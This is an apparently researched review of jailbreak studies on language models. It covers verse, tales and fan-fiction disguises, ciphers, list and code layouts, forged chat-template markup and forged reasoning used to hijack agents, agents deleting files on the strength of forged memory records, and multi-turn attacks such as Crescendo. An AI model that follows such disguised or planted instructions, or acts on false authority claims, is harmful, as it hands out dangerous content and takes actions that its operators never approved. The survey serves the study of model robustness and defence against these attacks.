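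| Model | Hand-written poems | Hand-written tales | AILuminate in verse | AILuminate in five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 57% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65% | 77% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 88% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70% | 94% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

All five models did worse on the tales than on the poems, and worse on the five styles than on machine-written verse. The last two columns give the better comparison because both sets of prompts started from AILuminate requests. The change is largest for gpt-oss-120b, which seemed to handle verse well but failed on more than half of the prompts that added a scholarly or literary task.

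This suggests that the added task matters a great deal, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different rewriting models, judges and mixes of hazards. Theology and bureaucratic jargon might also be stronger disguises than verse, even without an added task.

To separate the effects of style and task, a test would use four versions of each request, combining a plain or literary style with a direct question or an analytical task. Icaro Lab has tested plain questions, poems that ask directly, and literary texts with an analytical task, but not ordinary prose with an analytical task. If models failed as often on that version as on the literary texts, the literary style would contribute little to the attack's success.

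Prandi told PC Gamer that the team released its data after contacting the models' developers and receiving no response. The public version contains 3,600 prompts, and others can find and run the benchmark more easily because Inspect Evals' *AHB* page lists it in a public collection of AI tests. But developers can now also train on those prompts, so a better score on them in future may not mean that a model handles unfamiliar styles better.

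### Twelve kinds of fan fiction

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Voices Across Registers*, tried to separate the effect of style from that of known attack structures. They chose twelve types of fan fiction (fiction by fans about existing characters) from the website Archive of Our Own, including screenplays, stories told through letters, slow-burning romances and romances set in coffee shops. They call each type a register, meaning a recognisable variety of language.

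For each of 290 harmful acts, Luo and colleagues had a language model read samples of one register and write a request for a short scene in that register, with the harmful act at its climax. They sent these requests to six small open-weight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They counted an attack as successful when at least two of four judge models labelled it successful.

The fan-fiction prompts succeeded 73% of the time on average, against 28% for six existing single-message attacks. Those six attacks are also jailbreaks, so the 28% is not a baseline for plain prose. The gap was largest for the small Qwen models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the fan-fiction prompts succeeded 91% of the time and the existing attacks 15%. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 57% and 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

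The researchers then combined every register with seven "overlays": the structures of the six existing attacks, and a version with no added structure. This produced 84 combinations. Averaged over the twelve registers and eight models, the results were:

| Structure | Without fan fiction | With fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid narrative | 39% | 83% |
| Poem | 35% | 60% |
| Story within a story | 30% | 57% |
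| Happy ending | 28% | 63% |
| Gradual escalation in one message | 21% | 74% |
| Character without restrictions | 14% | 75% |
| No added structure | not tested | 77% |

Adding fan fiction made every existing attack more successful, but only the combination with the vivid narrative did significantly better than fan fiction alone. Most of the other structures added nothing to the fan fiction, and the poem structure lowered its success rate by 17 points.

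Luo and colleagues conclude that the register drives the results, but their own length test makes this less certain. Fan-fiction prompts are often longer than the other attacks, so the researchers had the same language model polish the six existing attacks and bring them to a similar length. The polished vivid narrative then succeeded on 66% of the requests from one source and 72% of those from the other, compared with averages of 74% and 72% for fan fiction. Ordinary storytelling without any fan-fiction samples worked almost as well, which suggests that the task of writing a detailed scene explains much of the success.

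The judging was more careful than in the humanities benchmark, although one of the four judges was the model that wrote the prompts. A member of the research team checked 200 answers without seeing the automatic labels, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable harmful content. This person agreed with 99 of the 100 answers that the judges had marked as successes, but also found 48 successes among the 100 marked as failures. The reported success rates may therefore be too low, though a second, independent annotator would strengthen that finding.

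The best evidence for an effect of style comes from comparing registers on the same task. In a further set of single-message prompts that all asked for a scene, success ranged from 68% for the weakest register to 89% for screenplays, so the voice of the scene seems to matter. To measure how much fan fiction adds overall, researchers would also need to request the same scenes in a neutral voice, which Luo and colleagues did not do.

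## Lists, code and other unusual formatting

An attacker can also keep a request's wording plain and change its layout or encoding. Encoded text may pass a filter that can't decode it, and a list or a block of code can make a request look like data to process. Fake markup can make a stranger's text look like a message from the user. This matters most for agents. In recent tests, well-known encodings almost never worked on two Claude models, but fake markup often hijacked agents built on models from 2024 and 2025.

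### Text that a model can decode and a filter cannot

A cipher replaces letters or words according to a rule. A capable model can often decode the request, while a filter may fail to recognise it. The model's refusal training can also fail if all its examples were in ordinary text.

Sorokoletova and colleagues list encoded requests, translation into rare languages, and pictures made of typed characters among the early cases, which date from 2023 and 2024. *SQL Injection Jailbreak*, a 2024 paper on a related attack, groups techniques like these by the ability they exploit, such as understanding code or several languages. These abilities also make a model useful, so developers can't simply remove them.

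Developers seem to have dealt with many of the well-known versions. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, each disguised in six fixed ways. The disguises included encodings, ciphers and splitting a request into pieces, but also role-play and encyclopedia-style framing. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The attack success rate was 0.17% for Opus 4.8 and 0.04% for Fable 5. When an attacker model used the target's replies to search for better wording, the rates were 8.5% and 5.0%.

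That gap is smaller than it looks, because Franco counts each disguise as a separate attempt but a whole search as one attempt. If we count by request instead, the disguises succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests (1.0%) on Opus 4.8 and at most 17 (0.2%) on Fable 5. The rates also pool all six disguises, so the average could hide a weakness to one of them.

Franco did not try the disguises on Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, so we can't assume it resists them equally well. On the two kinds of attack Franco ran against both models, Fable 5.1 failed 8.2% of the time and Fable 5 failed 2.7% of the time, although a different attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1.

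Some cipher attacks still work. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash through the companies' ordinary customer interfaces. A successful example shows that an attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it works.

A cipher also makes a question harder for the model to answer, because the model has to decode it first. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this effect at Anthropic. They gave Claude models multiple-choice science questions with and without 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%.

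These figures measure answer quality after a successful attack, not how often attacks succeed. They suggest that a cipher that ruins a weak model's answers may leave a strong model's nearly intact. The loss in quality may be greater for agents. In a preliminary test on an agent task, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

### Requests laid out as data or code

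A user can also write a request as a list, a form to fill in or a program whose output the model must predict. *BreakFun* (2025) hypothesises that this might work because a model focused on following a complicated structure may miss what the request means.

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks laid out as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a block of Python code. It started from 537 conversations in which people had talked a model into a harmful answer over several turns. Its method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), drops the model's replies and combines the attacker's messages into a single prompt in one of these layouts. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.25 or more counted as a success.

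| Model | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

The study's headline range of 70.6% to 95.9% and its largest gain, 17.5 points for GPT-4o, both come from the last column. That column is based on the most harmful answer from three tries at each conversation, while the original conversation gets only one try. Individually, the layouts did better than the original in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. The code layout raised GPT-4o's rate by 14 points, too large a change to attribute to chance with 537 conversations, but it lowered Llama 3's rate by 8 points.

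The condensed messages also drew fewer extremely harmful answers. When only the maximum score of 1 counted as a success, the single layouts succeeded less often than the original conversations in ten of the twelve comparisons.

The study does not include a version that joins the messages into an ordinary paragraph, so we can't separate the effect of the list or code from the effect of sending everything at once. The original conversations were also fixed scripts that nobody could adjust to the new models' replies, as a live attacker would. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the back-and-forth of a conversation matters.

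Ha and colleagues attribute the success of M2S to "contextual blindness", meaning that safeguards built to check a conversation turn by turn miss a harmful sequence when it sits inside a list or code. Their own test of a filter gives this idea little support, because the filter caught each layout more often than the original conversation. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, passed 66.1% of the conversations as safe, but only 56.6% of the bulleted lists and 58.5% of both the numbered lists and the code. More attacks got through, 71.0%, only when the researchers counted the best of the three layouts for each attack.

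Code can also make a successful attack look like a refusal. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested code-shaped prompts on four open-weight models, with a defence that made each model assess the request before answering. In 31% of the successful attacks on a Qwen model, the answer opened with a refusal and then completed the task inside the code. These answers made up only 0.55% of all attempts on that model, but a keyword search would count them as refusals. Persuasion attacks can produce similar answers. When Franco read a sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing before supplying the harmful content.

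An unusual format can also make models refuse more. *IndicJR* (2026) tested models in twelve South Asian languages. The models typically refused about half of the harmless requests when they had to answer in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, but almost none when they could answer freely. A low attack success rate in a strict format may therefore reflect trouble with the format rather than a better ability to recognise harm.

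### Why agents are more exposed

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers once a manager has approved the delivery. The agent looks up a delivery record with an address, a date and a note in which the supplier has typed "Approved by the warehouse manager", though nobody approved the delivery. Conventional payment software would treat the note as the contents of a text field and look for the approval elsewhere. The agent receives its instructions and the record as one stream of text, and has to work out how much authority each part has.

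*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) explains that developers format the stream with a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each message begins and ends and which parts are tool results. Developers increasingly train models to give the most authority to instructions from whoever runs the agent, less to the user's and the least to tool results. But a tool result can contain any text, including forged markers that could make the supplier's note look like a new message from the user.

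*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared planting instructions in tool results as plain text with planting them inside forged markup. It tested six models with public templates, including Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. With forged markup, the average attack success rate rose from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent calls the attacker's tool, and from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo, which runs longer tasks and checks whether the attacker's goal is achieved. Adding an invented conversation that made the action seem reasonable raised the InjecAgent average to 52%.

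The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 57% on GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% on Grok-2. Chang and colleagues also tested three closed models, whose templates are secret, with markup borrowed from open models. On AgentDojo, the most effective borrowed markup raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 6% to 40%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, five of the seven borrowed versions did worse than plain text.

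A marker's effect depends partly on how software prepares text for a model. A model reads text as tokens, which are numbered chunks, and many genuine markers have their own number. If someone types the same characters into a tool result, the software can convert them into that special number or into the numbers for ordinary text. The characters look identical in the logs either way. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two conversions on InjecAgent. Using the ordinary numbers cut the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B.

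Whoever runs the agent's software controls this conversion, so they can remove much of the advantage. But the standard setting covers only markers that a model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the website Hugging Face, which use 67 different configurations. In 33 of those, the setting misses markers for tool results, which carry text from strangers.

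### Sounding like a trusted source

On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, changing the numbers cut the success rate by only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the fake message from its text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that such textual cues can even outweigh genuine markers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it was treating text as the user's, a tool's or its own. They trained the probes on identical passages inside different markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

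The researchers then took real user messages and marked them as tool results. In four open-weight models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user. Together with Zhan and colleagues' results, this suggests that models use both markers and style, and that the balance differs between models.

Ye and colleagues next made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file while it summarised a web page. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, and some versions stated that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts in which the probes rated the command least like a user's message, and in 70% of those in which they rated it most like one.

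An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning. In a similar file-stealing test, a plain planted command worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. Imitating the model's style mattered more than the argument. In a chat version of the attack, rewriting the same reasoning in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

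Some agents act on a false claim even when it doesn't impersonate anyone. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that could delete files and was told to follow the most authoritative instructions. With a forged record claiming high authority in its memory, the agent called the deletion tool in all 150 trials on GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the record, it did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. In another test, all ten model versions carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. Much of the original result therefore comes from the models' tendency to act on whatever is in memory.

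Agents can do better when they have a way to check a claim. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested false warnings meant to make an agent abandon a legitimate task. When truthful labels showed where the warning came from, agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave up in 0%, 27% and 0% of cases. With forged labels, the rates were 0%, 20% and 7%. The percentages are consistent with as few as 15 trials per condition, so the small differences between truthful and forged labels mean little.

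The agents' logs show that they compared the warning with a trusted record. When the researchers altered that record, the agents gave up in 93% to 100% of cases, which was the right decision given the altered record. Likewise, an agent that looked up the delivery approval in the company's system could disregard the supplier's note, but it would still pay if the supplier could edit that system.

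## Why a change of style weakens refusal

The usual explanation for why stylistic attacks work is that, in training, a model learns to understand far more kinds of text than it learns to refuse. Experiments on open-weight models support this explanation for changes of grammar. There is less evidence for verse, and there seems to be no published test of whether a model still recognises a harmful request inside a poem.

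### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns language from a vast and varied body of text, but its safety training uses a smaller and more uniform set of examples. The model can then follow requests in forms that the safety examples never covered, and it may answer them without refusing.

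Their main example was Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. In spring 2023, they tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests. It complied with 3% of them in plain text and 34% when both the request and the answer were in Base64. When they encoded only the request, the rate was 9%, so even here the unfamiliar input explains only part of the increase.

The second explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing means failing at one of the other goals. GPT-4 complied with 7 of the 32 requests when Wei and colleagues told it to open its answer with a cheerful agreement, and with 2 when they told it to open with a plain greeting. They reason that a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes in ordinary text, so the model goes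 on to answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a user says that a request is for education or research.

Both explanations are hypotheses, which Wei and colleagues could confirm only indirectly because GPT-4 and Claude are closed models. Both can also explain almost any successful attack after the fact, but they lead to different predictions. If the unfamiliar form is the problem, adding that form to safety training should help, whereas an attack that relies on a rival goal may work just as well in familiar prose.

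A 2023 result suggests that refusal can depend heavily on a prompt's form. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request in the role-play attacks, which Anthropic had apparently trained it to resist. It also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when researchers put the question in the same role-play.

### Which explanation fits which style

Most of the styles in the earlier sections fit both explanations to some degree:

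| Style | Is the form unfamiliar? | Does another task compete with refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and encodings | Yes | Partly, since the model has to decode the text |
| Verse with a direct request | Probably | Perhaps, if the model treats the poem as a creative exercise |
| Tales and mock theology with an analytical task | Yes | Yes, the analysis |
| Fan-fiction scenes | Less clearly, since people often ask for fiction | Yes, writing a vivid scene |
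| Plain prose with an educational excuse | No | Yes, helping a student or researcher |

In their paper on adversarial tales, Bisconti and colleagues likewise attribute the success of verse mainly to mismatched generalisation, and say that tales add competing objectives. They think each attack probably involves both mechanisms.

A model's weakness to verse may be partly separate from its weakness to requests that come with a literary or scholarly task. For instance, gpt-oss-120b seemed to handle verse well but often failed when the request came with such a task.

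Bisconti and colleagues also say that poetry is common in general training data and rare in safety data. This is plausible, but they did not count the poems in either.

### Taking the poems apart

In May 2026, Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out which features of a poem weaken refusal. They worked with the Qwen3-14B results described earlier, in which the attack success rate was 10.44% for prose prompts and 46.92% for machine-written verse.

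The researchers sorted poetic devices into three levels. The first covers sound, vocabulary and sentence structure, the second covers rhyme, metre and stanza form, and the third covers imagery. They then took 30 pairs of prose requests and poems and changed one device at a time, removing it from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and adding it to prose requests that the model had refused. On average, the change reversed the result about 16% of the time, or in roughly 5 cases out of 30. If one device were responsible, changing it should have reversed the result consistently.

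Changes in vocabulary seem to explain part of why rhyme at first looked a little more important. Removing rhyme turned 5 of the 30 unsafe answers into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers. But in all seven of those cases, the researchers had to replace an explicit harmful word to make the rhyme work. In a harmless version, "oven" might become "a chamber of heat" to rhyme with "wheat". This explanation does not cover the five cases in which removing rhyme led to a refusal.

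In a follow-up test, moving the explicit terms from the prose into the poems changed the model's behaviour, but substituting fairly neutral words did not. The researchers conclude that literary attacks work because stylistic irregularities accumulate while the text loses words that the model has learned to treat as warning signs.

The evidence that poetic devices weaken refusal cumulatively is mostly one worked example. The model kept giving harmful answers to a poem about a cyber-attack as the researchers removed several devices, and it refused only when almost none were left. The researchers also tested combinations of devices but report no success rates, and they give no figures for the follow-up test on vocabulary.

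The 16% is also hard to interpret. The researchers started with poems that had worked and prose that had failed, so every reversal they could observe went in the expected direction. Some of those prompts were probably borderline, and any small rewording might have changed the result. A control test with rewordings that kept all the devices would have shown how often that happens.

### Trigger words or hidden meaning?

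The result on vocabulary has two possible explanations. Replacing an explicit term with a metaphor removes a trigger word and also makes the harm harder to recognise, and either change could weaken refusal. The softer vocabulary was deliberate rather than a side effect of writing in verse, because the researchers had instructed the rewriting model to disguise the requests.

A test on plain prose suggests that alarming words alone matter little. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful and harmless prompts, with and without such words, using 120 of each kind. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller relative of Qwen3-14B. It refused all the harmful prompts, with or without alarming words. The words did affect harmless prompts, and the model refused 59% of those that contained them.

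These findings may not conflict. Refusals were already at 100%, so a small effect of the words on harmful prompts could not show up. Trigger words might also matter more when a poem has already weakened refusal in other ways. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the explicit words in poems with equally clear but less common synonyms. If the attacks still succeeded, the missing trigger words would be the better explanation.

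### Attention in 72 numbers

Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined Qwen3-14B's attention weights, which set how much information the model draws from each earlier token when it writes a new one. The model calculates these weights in 40 successive layers, each with 40 separate units called heads. The weights for just the first 50 tokens of each answer came to about 600 gigabytes.

To make the prompts comparable, the researchers condensed the weights in four steps:

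- They kept only the highest weight that any of a layer's 40 heads gave to each token.
- They divided the 50 answer tokens into an early, a middle and a late phase.
- They combined the 40 layers into four groups that behaved alike.
- They sorted the words and punctuation of the prompt into six kinds: figurative language, the harmful request, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the" and "of", and punctuation.

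Each prompt has 72 averages, one for each combination of three phases, four groups of layers and six kinds of token. One is the average attention from layers 5 and 6 to figurative language early in the answer.

The researchers then trained linear probes on these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₂x₇₂ + b

The x values are the 72 averages, the w values are the learned weights and b is a constant. A score above zero means one label, such as "verse", and below zero means the other. If a probe does well on prompts it was not trained on, the 72 averages contain information about the label, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it. The researchers also trained two kinds of non-linear classifier, a small neural network and a support vector classifier, to find patterns that a weighted sum might miss.

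| What the classifier had to predict | Linear probe | Neural network | Support vector classifier | Always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe answer to prose | 67.3% | 63.8% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe answer to verse | 65.8% | 67.1% | 65.4% | 53% |

All three could tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but were only moderately better than guessing at predicting whether the model would comply. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not depend on the model failing to recognise poetry. They think it processes verse differently from prose, and that this difference is largely separate from how it detects harmful content.

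The first result is less informative than it looks, because the probe may have detected only length and layout. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. Punctuation and function words were the strongest clues to the format, ahead of figurative language, and the researchers counted line breaks as punctuation. Each attention head's weights also add up to one, so the average token receives less weight in a longer prompt.

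The weaker result could also be due to detail lost in condensing so much data. One of the four groups averages 33 of the 40 layers, so a strong signal in a few heads or late layers could disappear. The researchers acknowledge this loss of detail and suggest that safety-relevant processing may happen in parts of the model other than attention.

Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain behaviour. Sorokoletova and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace, who showed in 2019 that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights do carry some explanatory information if the alternative weights have to be realistic. Even if they do, Sorokoletova and colleagues studied only one mid-sized model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

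The probes could not test whether the model recognised harm, because all 2,397 prompts were harmful requests and there were no harmless poems for comparison.

### Could the model have misunderstood the poem?

Bisconti and colleagues suggested that small models may refuse poem prompts because they miss the poem's meaning. In that explanation, misunderstanding protects the model, which is the opposite of its role in the rival account that poems work because models fail to understand them.

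If a model's answer to a poem contains a usable method, the model must have worked out what the poem was asking for, so complete misunderstanding can't explain the answer. The Base64 test also shows that better understanding can make a model more vulnerable. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% and muddled or irrelevant answers to 91%.

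Partial misunderstanding is harder to rule out. A model might identify the procedure a poem describes without detecting that the procedure is dangerous. In the strictest form of mismatched generalisation, by contrast, the model detects the danger and still does not refuse.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

Other teams have tried to distinguish these two possibilities, though not with poems. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. It compared each model's internal activity at two points: the last token of the user's request, and a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn.

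At the first point, the activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered still resembled those it refused. At the second point, the activity mainly reflected what the model was about to do, and the harmful requests it answered resembled harmless ones. Refusal also depended partly on the markers themselves, since removing them lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

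To test whether these were separate signals, Zhao and colleagues altered the model's internal activity and asked it whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal pushed the answer towards yes, while strengthening the refusal signal tended to leave it at no. They report that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the model's internal judgement of harm. The attacks they studied used computed suffixes, persuasion and ready-made templates.

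In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a change of style by varying only grammar. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including questions, passives and conditionals. A conditional version of "Tell me how to bake bread" asks how someone would do it if they wanted to. They sent each request ten times to each of 16 open-weight models. The conditional was the most successful form on every model, and raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once by 15 to 71 percentage points.

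They then trained probes to tell harmful commands from harmless ones on similar subjects, and tested the probes on the other grammatical forms. Accuracy stayed at around 70%, while attack success varied widely. The change of grammar therefore preserved whatever information about harm the probes had detected. But 70% is a modest score when guessing gives 50%, so the probes may have missed subtler changes.

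A further experiment provides stronger evidence that refusal in Gemma-2 2B depends on grammatical form as well as harm. Klerings and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with commands. When they amplified it, the model refused every harmful non-command it had previously answered. Amplifying randomly chosen patterns had this effect only 18% of the time. Weakening the pattern while the model processed harmful commands stopped 23% of the refusals, but the model then produced harmful content for only 8% of the commands.

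The weakness probably comes from the training data. In three open datasets used for the later stages of training, commands made up between 59% and 87% of the user prompts that the researchers classified as commands or questions. When they trained a model on safety examples with varied grammar, the success rate of attacks phrased as conditionals fell from 85% to 8%, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

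However, grammar alone can't explain why the poems succeed, because the hand-written ones ended in an explicit instruction, the form that models refuse most reliably. If mismatched generalisation accounts for their success, some other unfamiliar feature of the poems must be responsible.

*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) similarly found that Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused prompts with the same meaning at different rates. The model refused 29.6% of prompts built around a harmful claim, but only 8.3% when the claim became a question. Adding an affirmative answer restored the original meaning, but refusals rose only to 19.4%. In 13 cases the model refused the claim but accepted both of the other versions. When the researchers replaced part of its internal activity with the activity from the original claim, it refused 12 of the 13. They chose this small sample because it showed the gap,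 so it helps locate the difference but is weak evidence of how common it is.

Refusal may also involve more than one signal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 internal patterns linked to refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT. In one test, replacing unsafe requests with requests on the same topics that were beyond the model's abilities raised refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. A change of wording can therefore change the reason for a refusal. This fits the earlier suggestion that models that refused the adversarial tales were only declining an odd task.

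The same methods could show whether models recognise harm in verse. Researchers would train a probe to detect harm in prose, then test it on harmful and harmless poems of similar length, subject and imagery. If the probe detected harm in the poems that drew unsafe answers, the model would have recognised the harm but failed to refuse. If the probe worked on other poems but not on those, the model had probably not recognised the harm.

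## Gradual manipulation over many turns

A conversation gives an attacker another way to avoid the explicit words that tend to trigger a refusal. The last message can refer to something the model wrote earlier and ask for more of it. Such attacks often succeeded against models from 2024 and 2025, even where a defence had stopped nearly all single-message attacks. Results vary widely between models. In one test, the same scripted conversations raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from under 1% to 34% but had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

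### The loop behind a multi-turn attack

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 published methods and fitted them all into one general loop. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", the name security researchers give to a survey that puts a field in order.) In the simplest case, with a single conversation, each turn t has five steps:

| Step | In symbols |
|---|---|
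| The attacker chooses a strategy, based on the previous one and the conversation so far | σₜ ~ μ(σₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁) |
| The attacker writes a message meant to bring the goal closer | qₜ ~ π(T, Hₜ₋₁, σₜ) |
| The model answers in the light of the whole history | rₜ ~ V(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁) |
| The message and the answer become part of the history | Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)} |
| A judge scores the answer against the goal | sₜ = J(rₜ, T) |

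T is the harmful goal and H is the history. The attacker uses rule μ to change strategy and rule π to write messages. V is the model under attack (the "victim") and J is the judge. The sign ~ means "drawn from", because the attacker and the model can respond differently each time. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold τ within N turns, that is, if sₜ ≥ τ for some t ≤ N.

The attacker's and judge's steps both use the goal T, but the model's step uses only the messages, including its own earlier answers. An attacker can therefore influence how the model reads the next message by influencing the model's current answer.

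The judge in this loop scores the attack but does not protect the model. In many experiments it also helps the attacker, who sees the score and adjusts the attack. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave their automated attacker this kind of feedback in *AMT-X*, and they note that a real attacker would not normally have it.

The success rate also depended heavily on the threshold for counting an attack as successful. Shen and colleagues tried seven harmful goals, one for each type of harm, on each of six frontier models with their default safety training and no added filters. Under a lenient threshold, which an answer could reach by meeting one key requirement, 97.6% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. When the answer had to contain complete, real and usable detail, 66.7% to 78.6% succeeded. Up to a third of the attacks therefore produced something harmful but incomplete. One goal per type of harm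 is too few to conclude much about any single type.

### Four ways to work on a quiz host

Li and colleagues sort the attacks by how the attacker organises the harmful goal. Suppose a quiz host knows that the answer to the final question is Canberra and has promised not to reveal it before the end of the show:

| Category | What the contestants do |
|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | One contestant chats about Australia, then about its cities, and then asks which of the cities the host has just mentioned is home to the parliament. |
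| Strategy refinement | One contestant asks for the same answer throughout but changes approach after each refusal, perhaps from joking to pleading. |
| Trajectory branching | Several contestants try different opening lines at once, compare notes and continue only with those that got the host talking. |
| Session splitting | Contestants ask separate hosts for the first letter, the number of letters and the nearest big city, and combine the answers afterwards. |

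In the last case, no host has revealed the answer, and a defence that monitors one session at a time would have little to detect.

Many attacks belong to more than one category. Li and colleagues place Crescendo, described below, under both escalation and refinement. They place conversations led by human testers under the first three categories. Two reviewers assigned the categories independently and agreed on 40 of the 45 methods.

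Researchers also disagree about what counts as a multi-turn attack. Li and colleagues treat TAP, which searches through a tree of possible prompts, as the standard example of branching. Shen and colleagues say TAP involves no conversation with the model, because it only keeps improving a single prompt. TAP would not qualify as a multi-turn attack under the definition used here.

The evidence is also uneven, because Li and colleagues ran experiments only on escalation and refinement. They found no public versions of branching or session splitting that they could take apart in the same way, so they analyse how these attacks work but give no new measurements of how often they succeed.

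### Crescendo and the human testers

The best-known escalation attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It opens with a general, harmless question about a subject and becomes more specific by referring to the model's own replies. The paper's title shows how the earlier turns help, because "that" is not alarming in itself and gets its meaning entirely from what the model has already written. The last request also looks like a small addition to work the model has already agreed to do.

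Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo in 2024 on ChatGPT, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's chatbot, and reported high success rates on all of them. They also built a tool that automates the attack. These systems are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but other researchers have since used Crescendo as a standard test.

One such test involved circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. An earlier study had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of several unfamiliar single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that automated Crescendo attacks on a model with circuit breakers still succeeded 54.2% of the time.

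Part of that gap could come from the number of tries. The automated attacker had up to ten turns and ten "backtracks", in which it withdrew a message that the model had refused and sent a different one, so the refusal disappeared from the history. The two rates also come from different studies with different judges. The researchers found that their judge model did not always apply their definition of success, so they carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

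People can do at least as well as automated attackers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), expert red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, used an ordinary chat window against four defences. Shen and colleagues summarise the result as a success rate above 70%, compared with reported single-digit rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences.

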